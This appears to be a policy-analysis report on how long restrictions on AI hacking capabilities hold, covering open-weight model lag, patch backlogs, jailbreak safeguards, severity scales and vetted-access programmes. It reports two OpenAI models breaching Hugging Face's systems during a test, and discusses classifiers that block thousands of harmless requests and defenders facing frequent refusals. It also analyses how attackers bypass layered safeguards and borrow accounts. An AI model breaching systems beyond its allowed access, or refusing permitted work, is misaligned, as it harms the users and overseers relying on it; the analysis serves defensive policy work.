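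The evidence is strongest for copy protection, the least dangerous of the three goods. Crackers announce their successes, so Volckmann could date them and compare the results across dozens of games. Chip smuggling is harder to measure because smugglers hide their successes, which is why the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom. The public record on stolen exploits mainly covers people who were careless or unlucky enough to get caught. Private jailbreaks and borrowed accounts are probably closer to stolen exploits than to cracked games in how visible they are, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are few.

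Volckmann's twelve-week figure can't be applied to AI either. A publisher knows roughly when most of its customers will have bought the game. There is no such schedule for installing security updates, and a hospital that hasn't installed one after a year is still exposed. A restriction on hacking ability may therefore need to last much longer than copy protection, and if defenders are slow to start, its later weeks could be as valuable as its first.

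Some kinds of offender have also been much easier to prosecute than others. Williams went to prison and Sun pleaded guilty, but the Russian broker received only US sanctions, according to CyberScoop. The third Super Micro defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and voices38 is still anonymous. Most employees of US AI developers live where US courts can punish them, and their employers know their names. The threat of prison should therefore deter insiders more than foreign resellers or anonymous jailbreakers.

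## How long a restriction lasts as costs fall: a model and the measurements

A restriction on an AI capability can end even if nobody steals, smuggles or cracks anything. Once one company has shown that a model can do something, others learn to build models that do it too, and the cost of catching up keeps falling. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, sets out an economic framework for this process. Counterproliferation here means keeping dangerous capabilities away from people the authorities don't trust.

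### RAND's framework

Each actor in the framework compares a capability's value to it with the cost of acquiring it. The cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the capability worth acquiring. The governments and companies that control access will tolerate only some of these actors and have to stop the rest. Stopping them takes more work as the number of interested actors grows, and may eventually take more than the controllers can sustain, even if nobody relaxes the rules.

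Sytsma concludes that such a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The conditions are probably roughly these, though this list is inferred from the framework and is not Sytsma's own: the cost falls far enough to attract many new actors, demand outgrows the access that the regime will tolerate, and the enforcement burden outgrows the regime's capacity. The second and third would be the ones policy can influence, because a government can decide how much access to tolerate and how to enforce the limit, but can only slow the fall in costs.

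The number of actors a restriction has to stop can grow faster than the number who want the capability. Suppose, using invented figures, that a capability costs $10 million to acquire, that 20 actors want it at that price, and that the cost halves every year. If the number of interested actors is inversely proportional to the cost, then after three years the cost is $1.25 million and 160 actors want the capability, eight times as many as at the start. If the regime tolerates ten of them throughout, the number it has to stop rises from 10 to 150, a fifteenfold increase.

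Export controls and rules on cloud access push the cost back up. In the example, a control that doubles the cost delays access by one year, and one that multiplies it by ten delays access by about three years and four months. These controls mainly affect actors for whom the capability is barely worth the cost. If the cost rises from $10 million to $20 million, an actor that values the capability at $12 million gives up, but one that values it at $100 million carries on.

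Sytsma also recommends enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Suppose that stopping ten actors costs $1 million a year and the regime can spend $10 million. If every further actor costs as much to stop as each of the first ten, the money runs out after about two and a half years. If the cost grows only with the square root of the number of actors, it lasts more than five and a half years. A classifier that screens every customer's requests is probably closer to the second case than an investigator who examines accounts one at a time.

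A safeguard can become more expensive to bypass while the same capability becomes cheaper to get elsewhere, and an attacker can use whichever route opens first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the routes as independent, each with a constant chance of success per unit of time, so their rates add. If stealing a model takes two years on average and waiting for a rival's release takes one, an attacker who can do either waits an average of eight months. Doubling the average time theft takes lengthens the wait by only about a month and a half.

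### Why leaders stay ahead and still lose control

Costs have fallen faster in the past than in the example. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Both cases imply that the cost halved about every six or seven months. At that rate, the number of actors in the example would grow from 20 to more than 900 in three years. But both cases are fairly old and involve much weaker models than today's, so the cost of hacking ability may be falling at a different rate.

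Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. More actors can train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and each actor can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Suppose the leading developer spends $1 billion on training a model and a smaller company spends $10 million. If costs halve every year, the smaller company needs about six years and eight months to match the leader's current model. By then the leader's $1 billion buys training that would cost $100 billion today, so the leader is as far ahead as before, but it no longer has exclusive control of the old capability.

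In practice, leaders have also increased their spending. The computation used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their advantage for defence, by offering tools that detect and stop attacks made with weaker models.

A lead in performance may not be enough, though. Some capabilities favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model. For example, an unpatched hospital server is no harder to break into because a stronger model exists elsewhere. In some fields, extra performance also eventually stops being useful, so followers catch up.

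The model also assumes that actors can use only what they have trained themselves. That assumption fails when a developer releases open weights, because one well-funded company has paid for the training and everyone else pays only to run the model. A criminal's cost for a capability then drops within a day from millions of dollars to the price of some computing. Distillation can make that release come sooner. Lead time therefore depends less on what criminals could afford to build than on how far the best open-weight developer is behind the frontier.

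### How far behind open-weight models are

The AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in the summer of 2026. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives results for general ability and for Epoch's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits.

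| Source and date | What it measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6–10 months |
| AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, led by GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
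| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |

The best current estimate of the lead time for cyber skills is four to seven months. The institute found that the lead time shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's October result does not suggest that it has shortened further. The two organisations use different tests, so a small difference between their figures is only weak evidence of a change.

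This range is only a rough guide for particular models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so a typical lag would put an open-weight equivalent between August and early November. GLM-5.3 came out in August, but on Epoch AI's index it was level with the closed models of about January or February, which predate Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found in June that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, and rivals may take longer to match a major advance than an ordinary improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, on sale since September, the same range would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027.

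Criminals can use substitutes that don't exactly match the restricted model. A consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The substitutes are also cheap. A long run on one of the institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. The models' safeguards hardly hindered the institute's testers.

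### Why a gap in months can mislead

Estimates of how long a restriction lasts can range from half a year to nothing, depending on the test used. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were at most about two months older. GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks. Zhipu had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, so its CyberGym score may be a poor guide to how well it can carry out the rest of a break-in.

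A lag in months also measures how long ago the leaders passed a given level, not how far ahead they are now. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on a general index, matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60. The average lag of four months that Epoch AI measured in May corresponded to eight points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

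Open-weight models may be less useful than their benchmark scores suggest. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open models with similar scores, in ways that are hard to measure. But the difference seems to be shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

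Other errors make the gap look too large. The AI Security Institute didn't optimize its setup for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. A determined group could spend months improving a downloaded model for one kind of attack. The institute also regards its simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because there are fewer of them and a model may stall for reasons unrelated to hacking skill.

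The most relevant date for an access restriction is when a freely available model can first do a particular harmful job, and an average score doesn't show that date. In a test of one such job, reported in October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Restricting stronger models no longer protected anyone from that kind of attack, even though GLM-5.3 was still six or seven months behind on the index.

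### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing is the clearest test of whether defenders can use a few months' lead. Anthropic reported that by early June 2026, the project's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Its announcement didn't include how many of those flaws had been fixed.

More information is available about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People have to check suspected flaws before reporting them. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 that the maintainers had fixed, according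 to company figures quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by the end of November, with 629 confirmed fixes. If both pairs of figures count the same things, the share fixed doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number still open tripled from about 1,500 to 4,460. Maintainers fixed about 19 flaws a week over those six months. At that pace, fixing the flaws still open in November would take more than four years, compared with a lead time of four to seven months.

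An outside count by the security company VulnCheck is even less favourable. Of 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported, only 217 were marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Since September, Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new findings and just 15 more fixes. VulnCheck's total of 37,966 is more than seven times the one EconoTimes gives, so it probably includes many unconfirmed flaws. That would explain a lower share of fixes, but not why VulnCheck found only about a third as many fixes as Anthropic counted three weeks later. In June, the security expert Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing was fixed, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic would not release the details.

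The low numbers could have causes other than careless maintainers. According to a news report reposted on longform.social, several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of staff, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design fixes. Some of the reports were also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among all the findings, nearly eight times the number of fixes.

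Well-staffed organisations did much better. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). Mozilla has paid engineers, controls its own code and can update most users' browsers automatically. A volunteer who maintains a small library has none of these advantages, and neither does a hospital that depends on it.

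Even a fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it helps attackers find the flaw. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes and eight more from 21 Windows fixes. GLM-5.3 later succeeded on Firefox, so building such attacks no longer requires a restricted model. Developers have traditionally disclosed a flaw about 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a fix, to give users time to update. Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. A shorter period puts pressure on slow maintainers but could expose users whose maintainers can't keep up.

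VulnCheck attributes 442 flaws in the main public catalogue to Anthropic, and it knew of only two cases in which attackers had exploited any of them. This is mildly encouraging. Defenders may have fixed the most dangerous flaws in time, or attackers may have had little use for flaws like these.

### A longer window or faster repairs

Commey's model gives a way to compare a longer restriction with faster repairs. Suppose that selected defenders get a model first and everyone else gets it after a window of length τ (tau, in years). The window succeeds if the defenders have their protection in place before the window ends and before the adversary gets a substitute elsewhere. If μ (mu) is the defenders' rate of deployment per year and λ (lambda) is the adversary's rate of finding a substitute, the chance of success is:

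μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose the adversary needs six months on average to find a substitute (λ = 2), defenders need a year to deploy their protection (μ = 1), and the window lasts six months. These inputs are invented, though the first is consistent with the measured lead times.

| Policy | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|
| Six-month window | 26% |
| Twelve-month window | 32% |
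| Permanent restriction | 33% |
| Six-month window, defenders twice as fast | 43% |

Doubling the defenders' speed achieves more than restricting the model permanently, because the adversary isn't waiting for the official release. The formula treats the deployment of fixes as a single event, but organisations install them at very different times, so it is better for comparing policies than for predicting success. At Glasswing's present rate of repairs, speeding up would probably have an even larger advantage.

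In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner makes a similar argument without the mathematics. She distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. It is feasible to watch the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, but keeping everyone away from a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year as the capability becomes cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

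Toner therefore proposes treating the gap between the leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. For cybersecurity, this could mean training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from major attacks. Modest restrictions lengthen the buffer, as do better forecasts, which let preparations start earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had reached a similar conclusion, that limits on the spread of AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

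Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work. The buffer may be too short, infrastructure operators may find it too hard to change their practices, or a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Glasswing's backlog suggests that the second problem is serious. But the backlog is a reason to pay for more repairs, and gives little support to the idea that a longer restriction would have been enough.

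### Restrict for longer

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) for lasting limits on access to the most dangerous capabilities. They want governments to track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, developers to protect their weights, and safeguards against malicious users. They think several defences are necessary because terrorists with AI could do harm on an unprecedented scale. If a single attack could kill millions of people, even a few months' delay is valuable, and adaptation that works most of the time isn't good enough.

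This argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for ransomware, where society already survives many successful attacks a year. The argument also depends on enforcement. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that limits on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and military confrontation, and were enforceable largely because the weapons need enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training the largest models, but not for running a model that anyone can download.

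Restrictions by one country or company also don't bind others. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the US government's June order against Anthropic. A Lawfare article argued that three years of chip controls had failed to open a lasting gap between American and Chinese models, though Chinese developers might have caught up sooner without the controls. When Zhipu considered GLM-5.3 dangerous enough to hold back, it delayed releasing the weights by only two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting policy of giving access only to vetted users. Two weeks is far too short for most of the repairs described above.

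### Release sooner to defenders

Supporters of wider access think that restrictions delay defenders more than well-resourced adversaries. In Commey's baseline, these adversaries need just over a year on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, because they can steal it, copy it or buy access. Ordinary defenders need about 17 months. After one year, 61% of the well-resourced adversaries and 50% of the defenders have an equivalent model. Immediate release would therefore have given access to the remaining 39% of these adversaries and the remaining 50% of defenders.

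These rates are assumptions. Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish everything. Casual attackers have almost no way to get a substitute, so release helps them most, and nobody can recall a published model. Each of the four policies Commey compares, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some assumptions.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, illustrates the case for wider access. In July 2026, two OpenAI models breached the company's systems during an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. ORF Middle East, a research institute, argues that whoever picks a few hundred organisations to approve can't predict who will be attacked next. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes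 a defence that stops one attack can go on to stop millions.

Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Glasswing's results support that criticism. Giving more people a tool that finds flaws does little good if the people who must fix them already have a backlog of thousands. Wider access would help more if it went to those who write and install fixes, and if developers paid for some of that work. A software developer who writes as jyn argued in September that current models can find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that the remaining difficulty is getting the repairs installed.

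### Control what turns a capability into harm

Sytsma advises using the time a restriction provides to secure the other inputs an attacker needs, because these may remain scarce after the models become widely available. In biology, these inputs are often physical. A person with expert instructions still needs materials and equipment, and companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers request. Toner lists such screening among the measures worth expanding.

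This approach is harder to apply to attackers who want money, because extortion needs few physical inputs beyond a computer and an internet connection. The scarce inputs are a way into a company with money and a safe way to get paid. Unpatched software provides the way in, and it is much less scarce than a safe way to get paid, as Glasswing's backlog shows. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can make payment riskier whichever model the criminal used, so this control still works after a new open-weight model appears.

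## What developers promise, and against whom

Anthropic and OpenAI have published goals for keeping attackers away from their models' most dangerous abilities, but neither promises to stop every attacker. Much of this material concerns severe or highly skilled attacks rather than ordinary crime.

### Narrow or very expensive

Anthropic stated its position most directly on 12 June 2026, the day it took Claude Fable 5 offline in response to the US government's order. It suspected no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It therefore aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly. It claimed this approach made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

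A year earlier, Anthropic's May 2025 standard had used stronger language. It required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably interpret this in several ways. "Very expensive" is also open to interpretation, because a ransomware gang can easily afford a $15,000 jailbreak that would be very expensive for a hobbyist.

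Anthropic uses several layers of protection, including access controls, refusal training, classifiers and later analysis of usage, because each of them sometimes fails. Suppose refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 5%. If the two fail independently, only 0.5% of requests get past both, and an attacker needs 200 attempts on average. But if every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the refusal training, 5% get through and the attacker needs only 20. A second layer therefore helps most when it works differently from the first. Analyzing usage later is useful because it can cover an account's whole history instead of one disguised request.

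The classifiers sort security requests into four categories, which Anthropic described in July:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data, evading security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until it can better limit access to trustworthy users |
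| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, studying known malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The safety margin consists of the requests in the last two categories that the classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. For example, if 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier with a small margin might catch 95 of them and block 1,000 harmless requests, while one with a large margin might catch 99 and block 20,000 harmless requests. The larger margin stops only four more harmful requests and inconveniences thousands of customers, but it also raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 20 to 100, and each failure gives the developer another reason to examine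 the account.

These classifiers don't cover some profitable crimes. Anthropic's exclusions include fraud, scams, theft from cryptocurrency wallets and financial crime in general. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded activities, but the aim of making bypasses narrow or expensive applies mainly to hacking, and a romance scammer may not need a bypass.

### Keeping records and fixing jailbreaks

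Keeping customer data for 30 days also helps Anthropic study and fix jailbreaks. Anthropic said that requiring this for Fable 5 "carries real costs for us with customers". A hospital or law firm, for example, may have promised its clients not to leave their records with another company.

A patient attacker can make these records less useful. The jailbreak search in the earlier example took about 2,600 harmful requests and 26 accounts. Spread evenly over a year, that is only about 210 requests in any 30-day period, or eight per account. But by the end of that year, open-weight models would probably have caught up with the model the attacker was trying to unlock. Monitoring can therefore protect a capability without catching anyone, if it slows attackers down enough.

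Anthropic's promise of fast fixes is limited. It says it will start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A jailbreak that helps one gang extort medium-sized companies would probably rank lower, and Anthropic's proposal doesn't include a deadline for fixing it. Anthropic also planned a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where outsiders report security flaws, for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks.

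People who report jailbreaks have found developers less dependable than this suggests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, the organization he leads, which tests models for many of the leading developers. The developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee they will act. Gleave also found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. An independent researcher without FAR.AI's contacts would presumably have even less influence.

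Much of the burden of these safeguards falls on legitimate users. Security professionals lose help with routine work. Biologists have a similar problem because Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development" and plans to give approved biologists better access.

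### A common scale for jailbreaks

Developers and governments had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was, which made the dispute in June harder to settle. The draft scale that Anthropic published in July has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

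| Criterion | What it measures | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the method into an attack | Many retries and skilled prompting | It works on the first or second try |
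| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the method | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, however it would score on the other measures. The developer may raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon. It may not lower the level.

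A jailbreak can become less serious over time even if nobody fixes it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. By this logic, Amazon's June bypass would probably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration.

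The scale is useful for deciding which reports to handle first, but it is a poor guide to an attacker's profits. A jailbreak that took months to find gets a low score for discoverability, yet it lasts because it is secret. In the earlier example with a 1% weekly chance of exposure per user, a single careful user made $150,000 while a seller with 100 buyers lost money. The scale also can't grade a jailbreak that nobody has reported.

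In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own version. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. The Forum's framework grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's criteria. A shared scale should make it harder for a developer to dismiss a serious report by using its own definition of "serious". It would do less to shorten the delays Gleave describes unless developers also agree on deadlines for each level.

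### OpenAI's standard for release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets a different standard for release. It requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. If the capability is "Critical", the requirement also applies during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

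GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI says its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from getting Astra to do either.

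This is a stronger commitment than Anthropic's "narrow or very expensive", but it covers fewer attacks. It doesn't cover a gang that breaks into a hospital through a flaw the hospital should have fixed a year ago, because the gang isn't exploiting an unknown flaw or attacking a well-protected target. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse a wider range of harmful requests than the commitment covers, so the gang might still fail to get help. But OpenAI could meet its own test for severe harm even if some ordinary extortionists got useful help.

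OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, and the classifiers that screen requests and answers may stop some of those. But OpenAI chose the jailbreaks, so the figure doesn't predict how Astra would do against someone with a new method. It also can't be used to estimate how much money or time an attacker would need.

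OpenAI warned that Astra's stricter safeguards could also slow, pause or stop paying customers' legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. Some of these checks are meant to stop the model from acting without permission, whoever is using it. The company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026).

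Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because Astra was close to the Critical threshold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for every stage from research to public release, including isolated test environments, alignment tests and close monitoring of the models' behaviour.

Outside reviewers still doubt that such frameworks would force a company to do anything it didn't want to. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the leading developers' frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" sets no numerical threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell how much remaining risk would be too much.

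### Fewer safeguards for approved defenders

In April 2026, OpenAI planned to open its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from limiting what models could do to checking who was using them. At the time, Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations.

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two main levels of access. OpenAI explained in August that Daybreak Blue removes the separate systems that screen security requests, but the model may still refuse riskier work, such as a test attack on a system in use. Daybreak Red offers a model trained to refuse less often. Someone who borrows a Blue account therefore has one fewer safeguard to get past, and someone with a Red account also meets fewer refusals.

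Approved users still face some restrictions. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to approved defenders but still blocked activities such as stealing passwords and hiding from security teams. An intruder on a borrowed account would need to do some of these things to make money, so the blocks are useful even when vetting fails.

A borrowed account with access to the newest restricted model might be worth a lot. OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November. In the company's own tests, the model wrote working exploits for 948 known flaws in the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. OpenAI initially limited access to selected Daybreak Red customers but plans to extend it to all of them. OpenAI has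 thus moved closer to Anthropic's approach for its most capable cyber model.

Demand for wider access is also strong. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) proposes putting the model inside a security company's product, so that the company's customers benefit without needing their own accounts. But each such company employs people with access to the model, and the outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April got in partly through a contractor.

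### Closed accounts and stolen weights

A developer runs every request on its own servers, so it can close a user's account, though the user keeps any answers they already have. It can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, because that copy runs on the thief's computers. Changing passwords, retraining classifiers or withdrawing the model from sale would not affect the stolen copy.

RAND (2024) studied how to protect model weights, drawing partly on interviews with 32 experts. It pointed out that stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas a thief would pay only for the computing to run the model and work out its basic structure. RAND also knew of one or possibly two irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day.

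The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. A leading model's weights can take up terabytes, while a jailbreak may fit in an email. At 100 megabits per second, copying one terabyte takes about 22 hours, so a company that limits and monitors outgoing data has a chance to stop the theft. Companies can also let most staff use a model without letting them copy it. Encryption protects a stolen file unless the thief also gets the key.

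RAND proposed five security levels, one for each band of attackers in the scale described at the start:

| Security level | Attackers that a company at this level should usually stop | Budget per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups | Up to $10 million |
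| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | Up to $1 billion |

Most attackers who want money are in the first three bands, so a company that actually reached level 3 would stop nearly all of them. Insiders are the hardest group to stop at that level, because someone like Peter Williams, the manager who sold his employer's exploits, doesn't need to break in.

Companies have sometimes excluded this kind of attacker from their security promises. Anthropic's May 2025 policy aimed to protect the weights of Claude Opus 4 from criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, but not from sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. The insider exclusion matters because a gang that can't break into the company may be able to pay someone who works there. Excluding these attackers was honest, and probably realistic for a company that had grown very quickly. But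 Opus 4 was far weaker than Mythos 5, whose weights would be worth much more to a thief.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI named the budget an attacker would need to defeat their safeguards when they announced them for Fable 5 and Astra. RAND's levels show that developers could do this. For example, a developer could say that it expects its safeguards against misuse to hold against a team with $100,000 and three months, and hire such a team to test them.

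### The November pause

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. He wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" needed for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Some launches had already been delayed, and the company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

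The same essay also announced that Anthropic was postponing the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to other work as part of this effort. The training delay is separate from the pause on releases, which lasts until the classifiers are good enough. Amodei gave no figure for "good enough" in the passage that Johnson quotes.

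The economic argument supports the reasoning behind the release pause. If a new model doubles what a criminal can earn from a bypass, a safeguard that costs the same to break is weaker relative to the reward. A developer has to raise the cost of a bypass at least as fast as the reward grows, or sell a less capable product. Pausing the release gives the developer time to strengthen the safeguards.

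Withholding a model from sale prevents jailbreakers from attacking it, but an employee, an intruder or anyone using an approved tester's account still can, so the security of the weights matters more during a pause. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators from organisations such as METR and SecureBio "employee-like access", according to Johnson. They may find problems the company has missed, but they also add to the number of people whose accounts an attacker could try to use.

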